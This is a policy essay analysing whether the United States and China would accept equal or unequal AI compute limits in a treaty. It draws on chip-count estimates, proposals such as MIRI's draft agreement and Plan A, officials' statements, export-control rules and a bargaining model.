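# Whether rival powers would accept unequal AI compute ratios

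## AI compute, limits on it, and the present balance between the United States and China

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence systems. The United States has roughly ten times as much as China. Researchers who fear that humans will soon lose control of AI have proposed that the two countries agree to limit their compute. Such an agreement would have to set either equal limits, which would end the American lead, or unequal limits, which would write China's weaker position into a treaty. The two countries have never negotiated limits of this kind, so any judgement about what they would accept has to be inferred from their present interests and from earlier agreements on battleships and missiles.

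### Why AI chips lend themselves to counting

Developers need compute to train AI models and to run them for users, which is called inference. Training a model takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months while software adjusts the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour. More chips allow larger models, more experiments and more customers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) describes amassing compute as the current path to breakthrough AI.

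A government that wanted to limit compute could count the stock of chips, usually in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) with the same processing power. Or it could count the arithmetic operations in a single training run, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and real training runs get perhaps 40% of that, so a run of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 H100s about a month.

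Chips are easier to control than the other inputs to AI. Anyone can copy an algorithm across a border in seconds, but chips are physical objects that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and a serious AI project needs thousands of them. As Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), only a few companies, including Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. Most of the chips sit in giant data centres, which use a power plant's worth of electricity and are hard to hide.

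The H100-equivalent is a crude unit because it measures processing speed but leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI, which publishes *AI chips*, found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while processing power grew only 2.6-fold. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip but 50% more memory bandwidth. A ratio in H100-equivalents would therefore probably understate the American lead.

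### An equal rule for unequal countries

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published a detailed draft of a limit, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to keep an AI aligned with human interests once it is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. They want governments to halt progress toward such an AI until someone solves the alignment problem, possibly for decades. Larger training runs and better algorithms both drive that progress, so the agreement would restrict both. Training runs need chips, which are physical objects that inspectors can check.

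The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% efficiency, that many chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

The training limit is the same for both countries, but it does not require them to hold equal numbers of chips, so a tenfold American advantage in hardware could remain after signing. Yet Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The limit is low enough that a Chinese company has already exceeded it with DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. With ten times the chips, American companies could serve far more customers, but they could not train a larger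 model than Chinese companies may train.

### Frozen, intermediate and equal quotas

Other agreements would limit the chips themselves. Each state would get a compute quota, the most AI compute it may hold or use. The compute ratio is one state's quota divided by the other's, so 10:1 means the first state's quota is ten times the second's. The term also applies to actual holdings. A frozen ratio keeps the proportion that exists on the day the states sign. Parity means equal quotas, whatever each side holds when the agreement begins. An intermediate ratio lies between those two.

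Suppose the United States starts with 100 units of compute and China with 10, and that the agreement lets the United States keep all it has:

| Agreement | What it fixes | United States may hold | China may hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ratio | The proportion at signature, 10:1 | 100 | 10 |
| Intermediate ratio | A negotiated proportion, here 1.75:1 | 100 | 57 |
| Parity | Equal quotas | 100 | 100 |
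| Equal rule on training runs | The largest permitted run | No quota (has 100) | No quota (has 10) |

A quota limits how much compute a country may have. If the United States has 100 units and China has 10, parity at 100 units would take nothing from the United States at first, and its lead would shrink only as fast as China could make or buy another 90. American export controls would hinder this unless the deal loosened them. Parity at 10 units would require American companies to give up nine-tenths of their chips. A government therefore needs to know both the ratio and the level to judge what it would lose under a deal.

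The 1.75:1 ratio in the table comes from Plan A, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group. *AI 2040*, the group's announcement, presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They hold back algorithms but let the stock of chips grow, reasoning that an operator can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm.

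Hamamoto's (2026) guide for the Japanese firm Timewell, *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the parties in the 90-page scenario agree to a plan giving the United States 35% of AI compute, China 20% and everyone else 45%. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, gives the same split for 2040, compared with 80%, 8% and 12% before the deal. The ratio of US to Chinese compute would thus fall from 10:1 to 1.75:1.

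Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, discussed it in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms and keep "a bit of a compute advantage", with the exact terms left to negotiation. The United States would still be ahead of China, by 35 to 20, but it would lose most of its present lead. Its share of the world's compute would also drop from four-fifths to about a third, which a ratio between the two countries doesn't show.

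Forethought estimates, however, that world compute under Plan A would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The American stock would grow more than 4,000-fold by 2040, and the Chinese stock about 25,000-fold. An official in Washington could see this as a windfall or a surrender, depending on how much weight they give to China's position.

Plan A also includes a way to restore the old ratio. Each country keeps as much compute as it had before the deal in "cold storage", and builds its new data centres where the other side can destroy them. If the deal collapses and both sides destroy each other's new data centres, the ratio returns to something like 10:1. Forethought doubts that either government would do this, given the economic cost. If neither did, China would enter the renewed race far stronger than it is now.

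### The present balance

How unequal the two countries are depends on what one counts. The most recent estimate, from October 2026, counts compute by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, a ratio of about 7:1. An older count by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, found a similar US share, with nearly three in four of the large clusters of advanced AI chips located in the United States in May 2025.

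Counting compute by owner makes the gap much wider. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than 70%. Those five companies owned 13 or 14 times as much as all Chinese companies combined, not counting other American owners.

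The 5% and 10% figures for China's share conflict less than they seem to. They differ partly because an American company's data centre abroad counts as American by owner but foreign by location. The ownership figure also omits smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of these is 660,000 H100-equivalents, in a world stock of about 20 million, which alone would raise China's share from just over 5% to more than 8%. The figures also cover different periods, since one stops at the end of 2025 and the other runs into 2026.

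In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and Tan estimated the American advantage at between 9:1 and 12:1, a range that falls between these results. They counted each country's stock of processors and weighted each processor by its effectiveness. They acknowledge that the Chinese figure is uncertain, because it depends on estimates of the chips already installed, legal imports, smuggling, the lifespan of each type of chip and the output of Chinese factories. Public estimates of Huawei's production for 2025 differed by a factor of four. About 10:1 is a reasonable working ratio, but the evidence doesn't settle whether the true figure is closer to 8:1 or 12:1.

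Counting AI chips by location or by owner does not show who uses them. Most leading AI developers rent the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If a Chinese company rents servers abroad, neither method counts those chips toward China's total, even though the company benefits from them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is a first attempt to estimate use, and it covers five leading developers.

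If a treaty froze the current ratio of American to Chinese compute, that ratio would be about 7:1 if negotiators counted by location and perhaps twice that if they counted by owner. The counting method would therefore affect China's quota, and China would do better from a count by location. American companies might also benefit from that method, because their data centres in the Gulf or Europe would fall outside the American limit.

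The ratio also depends on the date at which it is frozen. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If sales grow steadily at that rate and few chips go out of use, the past year's sales make up about 60% of all AI compute. A ratio frozen one December could therefore be quite different from one frozen the next, and both sides would have reason to buy as many chips as they could before the cut-off. American export policy, which some in Washington want to tie to a target ratio, could also change the balance. China's share by ownership had fallen over time up to the end of 2025.

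### What it would mean to accept a ratio

A government can accept a limit by signing it, ratifying it, complying with it in secret as well as in public, or staying in when circumstances change and the limit begins to hurt. Ratification makes the text binding and, for an American treaty, requires two-thirds of the Senate. In practice, a government may do some of these things without the others. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear missiles and bombers in 1979, and both countries kept broadly to its limits for several years even though the Senate never voted on it.

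Staying in a deal may be the hardest thing to promise. Alexander notes that the START and New START treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades but were suspended in 2023 over the war in Ukraine and expired in 2026, while the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, puts its own chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years at roughly 48%, and the chance that anything like it happens at all at between 3% and 15%. These are guesses by people who favour the deal, but they suggest that getting both countries to sign is the larger obstacle, and that the deal could still fail after that.

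### Where the talks stand

The United States and China are not close to signing a limit on AI compute. In 2024 they agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, after a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI due in November. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, wrote on 6 November, before the dialogue, that the arrangements are confidence-building measures rather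 than arms control. They are voluntary, have no verification or enforcement, and do not change the balance of AI power.

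## What Washington and Beijing say they want

American officials say they want to stay ahead of China in AI, while Chinese officials say they want every country to have an equal right to develop it. Neither government has named a compute ratio it would accept in a treaty, but their statements since 2022 rule out only some agreements.

### The American aim of staying ahead

Before 2022, American export policy generally aimed to keep China one or two generations behind in key technologies. As Phillips-Robins and Tan recount, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that year that the United States would instead seek to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips and certain other technologies. Taken literally, this would rule out agreeing to any fixed compute ratio, because even a treaty that froze the American advantage at 10:1 would prevent it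 from reaching 20:1.

Donald Trump kept the aim but called it dominance. His executive order of January 2025 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order doesn't define dominance or mention compute. "Enhance" suggests that keeping the present lead would not be enough. But a president could accept a limit on chips and still claim to be enhancing dominance in AI models or in foreign sales of American technology.

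The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, describes denying adversaries access to advanced compute as a matter of national security. In its opening pages, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Parity seems hard to reconcile with these goals. A frozen ratio might be compatible with them, because it would hold China to about a tenth of American compute.

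Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has said that more than half of the world's AI compute should be in the United States. The United States could meet that goal with a lead over China of only about 1.6:1. Third countries have about 18% of AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so if they kept that share and the American share fell to just over 50%, China could have almost 32%. Plan A would give the United States a larger lead over China, at 1.75:1, but it would fall well short of Lutnick's goal because third countries would hold almost half of the total. A government that took the goal seriously might therefore object more to the quotas for Europe and the Gulf than to China's.

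Trump's cabinet spoke more directly about China in 2026. Before the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, said that the United States could discuss AI with the Chinese because "we are in the lead". He called keeping that lead "of utmost importance", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). After the summit, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the most advanced technology to a country that could copy it and pull ahead. In September Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins."

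Bessent's remark matters most for a compute agreement because he presents the US lead as a condition for talks. If American officials believe that China negotiates only because it is behind, they will see parity as giving up China's reason to negotiate.

### American targets for the ratio

Some Americans have proposed explicit ratios, but as guides to export policy rather than treaty terms. The strictest proposal came from John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). In an August 2025 letter to Lutnick, he proposed limiting China's total compute, including both domestically made and purchased chips, to 10% of America's (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). American companies could sell China chips that were at most slightly better than the best Chinese factories mass-produce, and the Commerce Department could refuse licences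 as China's total approached 10%.

Moolenaar also wrote that the gap should be "overwhelming and ever-widening". A fixed percentage would still let the gap widen in absolute terms if both sides' quotas kept rising. With 100 units against 10, the gap is 90 units. If both stocks grow tenfold, the ratio is still 10:1 but the gap is 900 units.

A treaty would even give him something that export controls can't, which is an obligation on China to stay below 10%. Under his proposal, if Chinese factories alone pushed the total above that line, Washington could stop selling chips but could not stop the factories. An American hawk who trusted the inspections could therefore prefer a frozen ratio to the current policy, although few hawks are likely to trust them.

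In January 2026, however, the Commerce Department issued a rule allowing American companies to sell China certain advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200. Sales of each chip are capped at half the number that American customers have bought, and a separate tariff gives the US government a quarter of the value. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) estimated that China could buy up to 850,000 H200s under the cap, since Nvidia had sold about 2 million, some 85% of them to American customers. Including a similar chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, the total was equivalent to about 890,000 H200s, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

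This 50% limit applies to each chip model separately, and American companies have moved on to newer models that China may not buy, so it does not translate into a 2:1 ratio in total compute. Still, if Chinese companies had bought everything the rule allowed, their compute would have grown by more than four-fifths. By Epoch AI's figures, they owned a little over 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and an H200 has the same processing power as an H100.

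However, the increase would happen only once. CNAS points out that American compute has been growing about threefold a year, while American purchases of the H200 have nearly stopped, so the cap is almost fixed. The American lead would shrink at first and then widen again. CNAS also calls the rule a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve sales above the cap at any time.

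Phillips-Robins and Tan of the Carnegie Endowment consider the 50% cap too generous. They propose that Washington set a target for the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute, "perhaps around 8 or 9 to 1", and adjust the quality and number of exported chips to reach it. They accept that the administration wants to sell chips and look for the safest way to do so. Moving from 10:1 to 8:1 would let China's stock of compute grow by a quarter if America's stayed the same.

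| Proposal | What it would limit | US-China ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's goal | The share of world compute outside the United States, to less than 50% | None fixed; about 1.6:1 would be possible |
| Moolenaar, August 2025 | China's total compute, to 10% of America's | At least 10:1 |
| Commerce Department rule, January 2026 | China's purchases of each approved chip, to 50% of American purchases | None fixed |
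| Phillips-Robins and Tan, April 2026 | Chip exports, to keep a chosen balance | About 8:1 or 9:1 |

Of the four, only the January rule is a regulation, and it sets no national ratio. The two proposals that set one are close to the present balance and far from Plan A's 1.75:1. They also leave the decision with Washington, which could tighten the ratio the following year. A treaty would remove that freedom, so an official who supports 8:1 as an export policy might still refuse to sign it.

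### Whether dominance is negotiable

A government that plans to trade away part of its lead has good reason to say it never will. Bessent and Rubio would probably have said the same things whether "dominance" was an opening bid or a fixed aim. The administration's actions are better evidence, though some suggest it would bargain and others suggest it would not.

The chip sales suggest that Washington is somewhat flexible about the size of its lead. The Trump administration offered China the equivalent of 890,000 H200s in return for a share of the revenue and a larger market for American companies, which a government that wanted the largest possible lead would not do. According to Fudan University, the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, each for up to 75,000 chips. When asked about chip controls on his way home from Beijing that month, Trump said "something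 could happen on that".

Later decisions went the other way. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the new measures also cover chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. If Trump had wanted to bargain with the controls, the summit would have been the natural place to offer to loosen them. He might have tightened them beforehand so that he could concede more later, but nobody has reported such an offer.

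Officials who restrict the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad would presumably want a treaty to count it toward China's quota, so counting compute by location or by owner would not satisfy them.

Trump has been less consistent about regulating AI than about leading in it. In September he dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, he told NBC it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails", though he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle" AI, according to the White House press pool, quoted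 in IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

In Anadolu Agency's Turkish report of the speech, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), the regulation Trump opposes is "globalist" rather than "robust". The difference would matter to a negotiator. Opposition to robust regulation would include opposition to any compute quota, but a president who opposes globalist regulation might reject a world AI agency and still sign a deal between two governments.

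The United States would probably negotiate over the size of its lead but not give it up entirely. Officials have already traded some of the lead for money, so they might trade more of it for safety. An administration could present an intermediate ratio, even a fairly low one, as continued dominance, but it could not easily present parity that way. Congress could block either. This is an inference from one administration's behaviour over two years, and a serious AI accident or a new president could change the American position.

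### China's equal right to develop AI

Xi Jinping set out China's position in October 2023, in a document called the Global AI Governance Initiative. Its central principle is that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, "should have equal rights to develop and use AI". Xi's government also opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a description that fits American export controls. It supported talks at the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI, and called for AI always to remain under human control. The initiative proposes no limit on compute and no formula for sharing it.

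In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, the Chinese government released its own at a conference in Shanghai. The Chinese plan calls for more data centres and computing power around the world and for help for developing countries that lack them. Premier Li Qiang warned at the conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

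These proposals concern the spread of AI, and they suggest that Beijing would rather negotiate in a large forum than alone with Washington. Chinese diplomats have kept to that preference. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that three days after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun welcomed the talks with the United States but said that the UN should have the central role in building "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system". A private deal between the two countries to divide most of the world's compute would be hard to reconcile with that position, even if China received a generous share.

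China's domestic plans put more weight on growth. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies, and for a larger supply of computing power. For these goals, the level of a compute quota matters more than the ratio between the two countries. A quota that held China to its present stock would contradict the plan directly, but one that let both countries grow in proportion might not, at least until Chinese factories could make more chips than the quota allowed.

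### Equal access or equal holdings

"Equal rights to develop and use AI" could mean that every country should have access to the technology, or that every country should be allowed as much of it as any other. China could accept a smaller quota only under the first meaning.

The text better fits a demand for access than a demand for equal amounts of compute. Xi's principle covers all countries, and nobody in Beijing has suggested that a small country such as Laos should have as many AI chips as China. Chinese complaints also tend to be about obstruction. After American agencies accused Chinese developers of copying the abilities of American models, China's Commerce Ministry replied that the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). China can object to a monopoly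 without demanding an equal share of the market.

Equal access would still be a demanding standard, because a quota limits how much a country can build, and a frozen ratio would make permanent a gap that American export controls helped create. According to the Fudan University analysis, Beijing won't accept Washington's "conditional approval" of chip sales in place of fair market access, partly because doing so would recognise American authority over the supply chain. If that is right, an unequal quota would have to come with a dependable right to buy or make the chips it allows.

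The initiative also calls for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" for all countries, but an equal rule can produce unequal quotas. If negotiators set quotas in proportion to economic output at market exchange rates, the United States would get roughly one and a half times as much as China, close to the ratio in Plan A. If they used population, China would get about four times as much as the United States. China could defend the output-based quotas at home as the result of a neutral formula. A 10:1 ratio has no basis except the balance on the day of signature. China could also defend the limit on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose, since it is the same for everyone.

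Beijing's reaction to an American essay in September 2026 may show how much inequality in compute it would accept. In the essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a worldwide slowdown in AI development that would include China, while the United States kept restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to stay ahead. That combination resembles a frozen ratio, or something worse for China. Guo answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". According to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, Beijing wonders what cooperation would consist of if the United States wants help with safety while cutting off China's compute.

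But Amodei does not speak for the American government, and his essay was not an offer that China could bargain over. The hostile reply shows that Beijing dislikes a slowdown combined with export controls, but not that it would refuse a smaller quota if the controls were lifted. China's published principles also contain no demand for parity, but they were written largely for an audience of developing countries, and China may ask for more in a negotiation with the United States alone. It has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones (Renshaw and Hunnicutt 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

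### What the two governments wrote down in 2026

After the September summit in Washington, each government published a list of results, and the two lists nearly match on AI. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a further exchange "by November 2026" and a communication channel for incidents. China's list, published as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the same channel and the same dialogue, which the Chinese call the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". According to Yonhap, the White House said the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese list does not use it. Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so the American title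 doesn't mean that the talks are confined to systems smarter than humans.

Neither passage mentions chips, compute or limits of any kind. Both governments recorded that their relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". That phrase is broad enough for either side to cite to support almost any ratio.

According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that both countries have strong AI capabilities and should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". This was probably a reference to export controls. Xi also spoke of a "spirit of equality", but about trade. On AI, he asked for dialogue, joint work against misuse, and human control, and the ministry's account mentions no request for equal capabilities. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US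 ties* (2026) adds that Trump stressed the need to keep talking about a technology that bears on the future of humanity. These Chinese accounts present the two presidents as leaders of AI powers with a shared duty. Bessent, by contrast, had described China in May as "substantially behind us".

The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ more. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. The Chinese report, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), records no such agreement. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control", but he doesn't mention the military. Governments often publish different accounts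 of the same conversation, so this doesn't prove that anyone misreported it. But differences this large would make a compute ratio unworkable, so both sides would have to sign a single text that specified the ratio and defined a chip.

Washington and Beijing have not put unequal compute ratios on the agenda for their talks. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that later rounds might cover how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and how to keep cyber and biological weapons capabilities away from terrorists and criminals. Agreements on all of these issues would still leave each country free to build as many data centres as it could afford.

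## How each side compares a quota with having no agreement

A government free to build as many data centres as it can afford will compare any compute quota with its no-deal outcome, which is the compute it expects to have if it keeps building. China might accept a small quota if it expected to end up with even less without one, and the United States might refuse a 5:1 lead if it expected to reach 20:1.

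### How a deal can leave both sides better off

Political scientists worked out the logic of such choices by studying war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when both could save the cost of fighting by agreeing to the same result beforehand. In his example, two players can agree how to divide $100 or go to war, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. Fearon calls these divisions the bargaining range.

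The range disappears if both players are too confident. If each is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80.

An arms race is wasteful in the same way. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) treats war and arms races as interchangeable in its model, because both are expensive ways to reach a result that the two sides could have negotiated. The paper puts the world's military spending in 2016 at $2.7 trillion. A deal that avoids some of this spending creates a surplus that the two sides can divide.

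This theory applies less well to AI compute than to missiles. A limit on missiles saves money because missiles earn nothing, but data centres earn revenue, so a quota that stops a company from building one could cost the country more than it saves. A compute deal would probably have to offer governments something else, such as a lower risk of war or of losing control of AI.

### A worked example with invented numbers

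The same reasoning works with shares of compute. Let q be China's share of the two countries' combined compute under a deal. Without a deal, Beijing expects China's share to be eC and Washington expects it to be eU, both averaged over the years the deal would last. Let sC and sU be what China and the United States each save through the deal, in the same units, so that a saving of 0.10 is worth as much to a government as another tenth of the combined compute.

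Beijing does at least as well with the deal if q + sC is at least eC, so the lowest share it will accept is eC − sC. Washington's own share is 1 − q with the deal and, by its own forecast, 1 − eU without it. The highest Chinese share it will accept is therefore eU + sU. An acceptable q must satisfy both conditions:

eC − sC ≤ q ≤ eU + sU

Such a q exists only if the two sides' combined savings, sC + sU, are at least as large as their disagreement about the future, eC − eU.

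Suppose that, without an agreement, Beijing expects China to reach 30% of the combined compute and Washington expects it to reach 5%, a disagreement of 25 percentage points. The numbers in this example are invented. If an agreement saves each side the equivalent of 10 points, Beijing wants at least 20% and Washington will allow at most 15%, so there is no deal. If it saves each side 15 points, they can agree on any Chinese share from 15% to 20%, which means an American lead between about 5.7:1 and 4:1.

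With the same expectations, each ratio requires different savings:

| US-China ratio | China's share (q) | Savings Beijing needs | Savings Washington needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:1 (frozen) | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 5.7:1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4:1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1.75:1 (Plan A) | 0.36 | None | 0.31 |
| 1:1 (parity) | 0.50 | None | 0.45 |

Washington would accept parity only if it valued the deal's benefits at almost half of the two countries' combined compute. Beijing would accept a frozen ratio only if it valued them at about a fifth of that total.

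Disagreement about the future is the main obstacle to a deal in this example. If both governments expected the present 10:1 ratio to continue, savings of only 0.02 each would make any ratio from about 13:1 to 8:1 acceptable to both. The example is greatly simplified, since it counts every percentage point of compute as equally valuable and ignores the level of the quotas. But it shows that one of the most important facts is how many chips each side thinks China can make.

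### Forecasts of Chinese chip production

American forecasters expect China to stay far behind. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so the gap is wider in H100-equivalents: about 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's.

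The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of it abroad before American export controls took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, it would produce roughly 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

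Export controls also hold back Huawei's processors. SMIC, which makes them, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to fit about twice as many transistors as Huawei's into the same area until at least 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuitry, but its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to do the same with better circuits.

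McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis from December 2025, reached a similar result by a simpler method. It compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans and assumed that Huawei would make twice as many chips as the highest public estimates. Even so, it forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. McGuire uses the forecast to argue for keeping export controls, but Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is almost the same.

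Chinese production plans allow a more hopeful reading. Epoch AI adopts an industry estimate that the Chinese memory maker CXMT will start 100,000 wafers of high-bandwidth memory a month by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 1% in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic. It calls 2028 China's "natural catch-up moment" in memory and gives 2027 or 2028 as the date for processors, though it describes processors as the hard part. It also cites almost 14-fold growth in Huawei's AI chip revenue over nine quarters, but revenue in a protected market is weak evidence of how the chips compare with Nvidia's.

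These forecasts suggest rough but realistic values for eU and eC. If China had to rely on its own chips, its share of new compute would be below 5%, so an American official could reasonably expect the present 10:1 lead to grow. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would make only 11% to 15% of the two companies' combined output in 2030, even if Nvidia's output stopped growing in 2028. Anyone expecting 30% would have to assume some other change, such as the end of export controls, large imports or a breakthrough in the 2030s. The comparison is rough because other companies also make AI chips, Nvidia sells to many countries, and a country's stock changes more slowly than its yearly output.

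If Beijing believed the main forecast, it should welcome a frozen ratio, provided that the deal let it buy whatever compute its own factories couldn't supply. Its quota would be one-eleventh of the combined compute, which is more than those factories could supply for years.

U.S. export policy also affects how much compute China would have without a deal. McGuire calculated that selling China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Selling chips without a deal therefore raises the lowest quota that Beijing would accept, while tighter controls lower it. But the controls also have a downside for the United States. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets during the dispute, and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States had to resume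 chip sales to get them back.

### What Beijing may know or believe

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what share of compute it expects. Its public goals are ambitious, but it may not expect to meet them. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race* describes a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a new state fund of about $138 billion that invests in AI, chips and other advanced technology.

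China's purchases are just as hard to interpret. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, Chinese regulators banned companies in 2025 from buying Nvidia's H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, ostensibly to promote domestic chips. The ban could mean that Beijing did not expect to stay short of compute. McGuire thinks it was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, though he allows that Beijing may not realise how little Chinese factories can make. Beijing may also have accepted a shortage for a few years to give Huawei customers.

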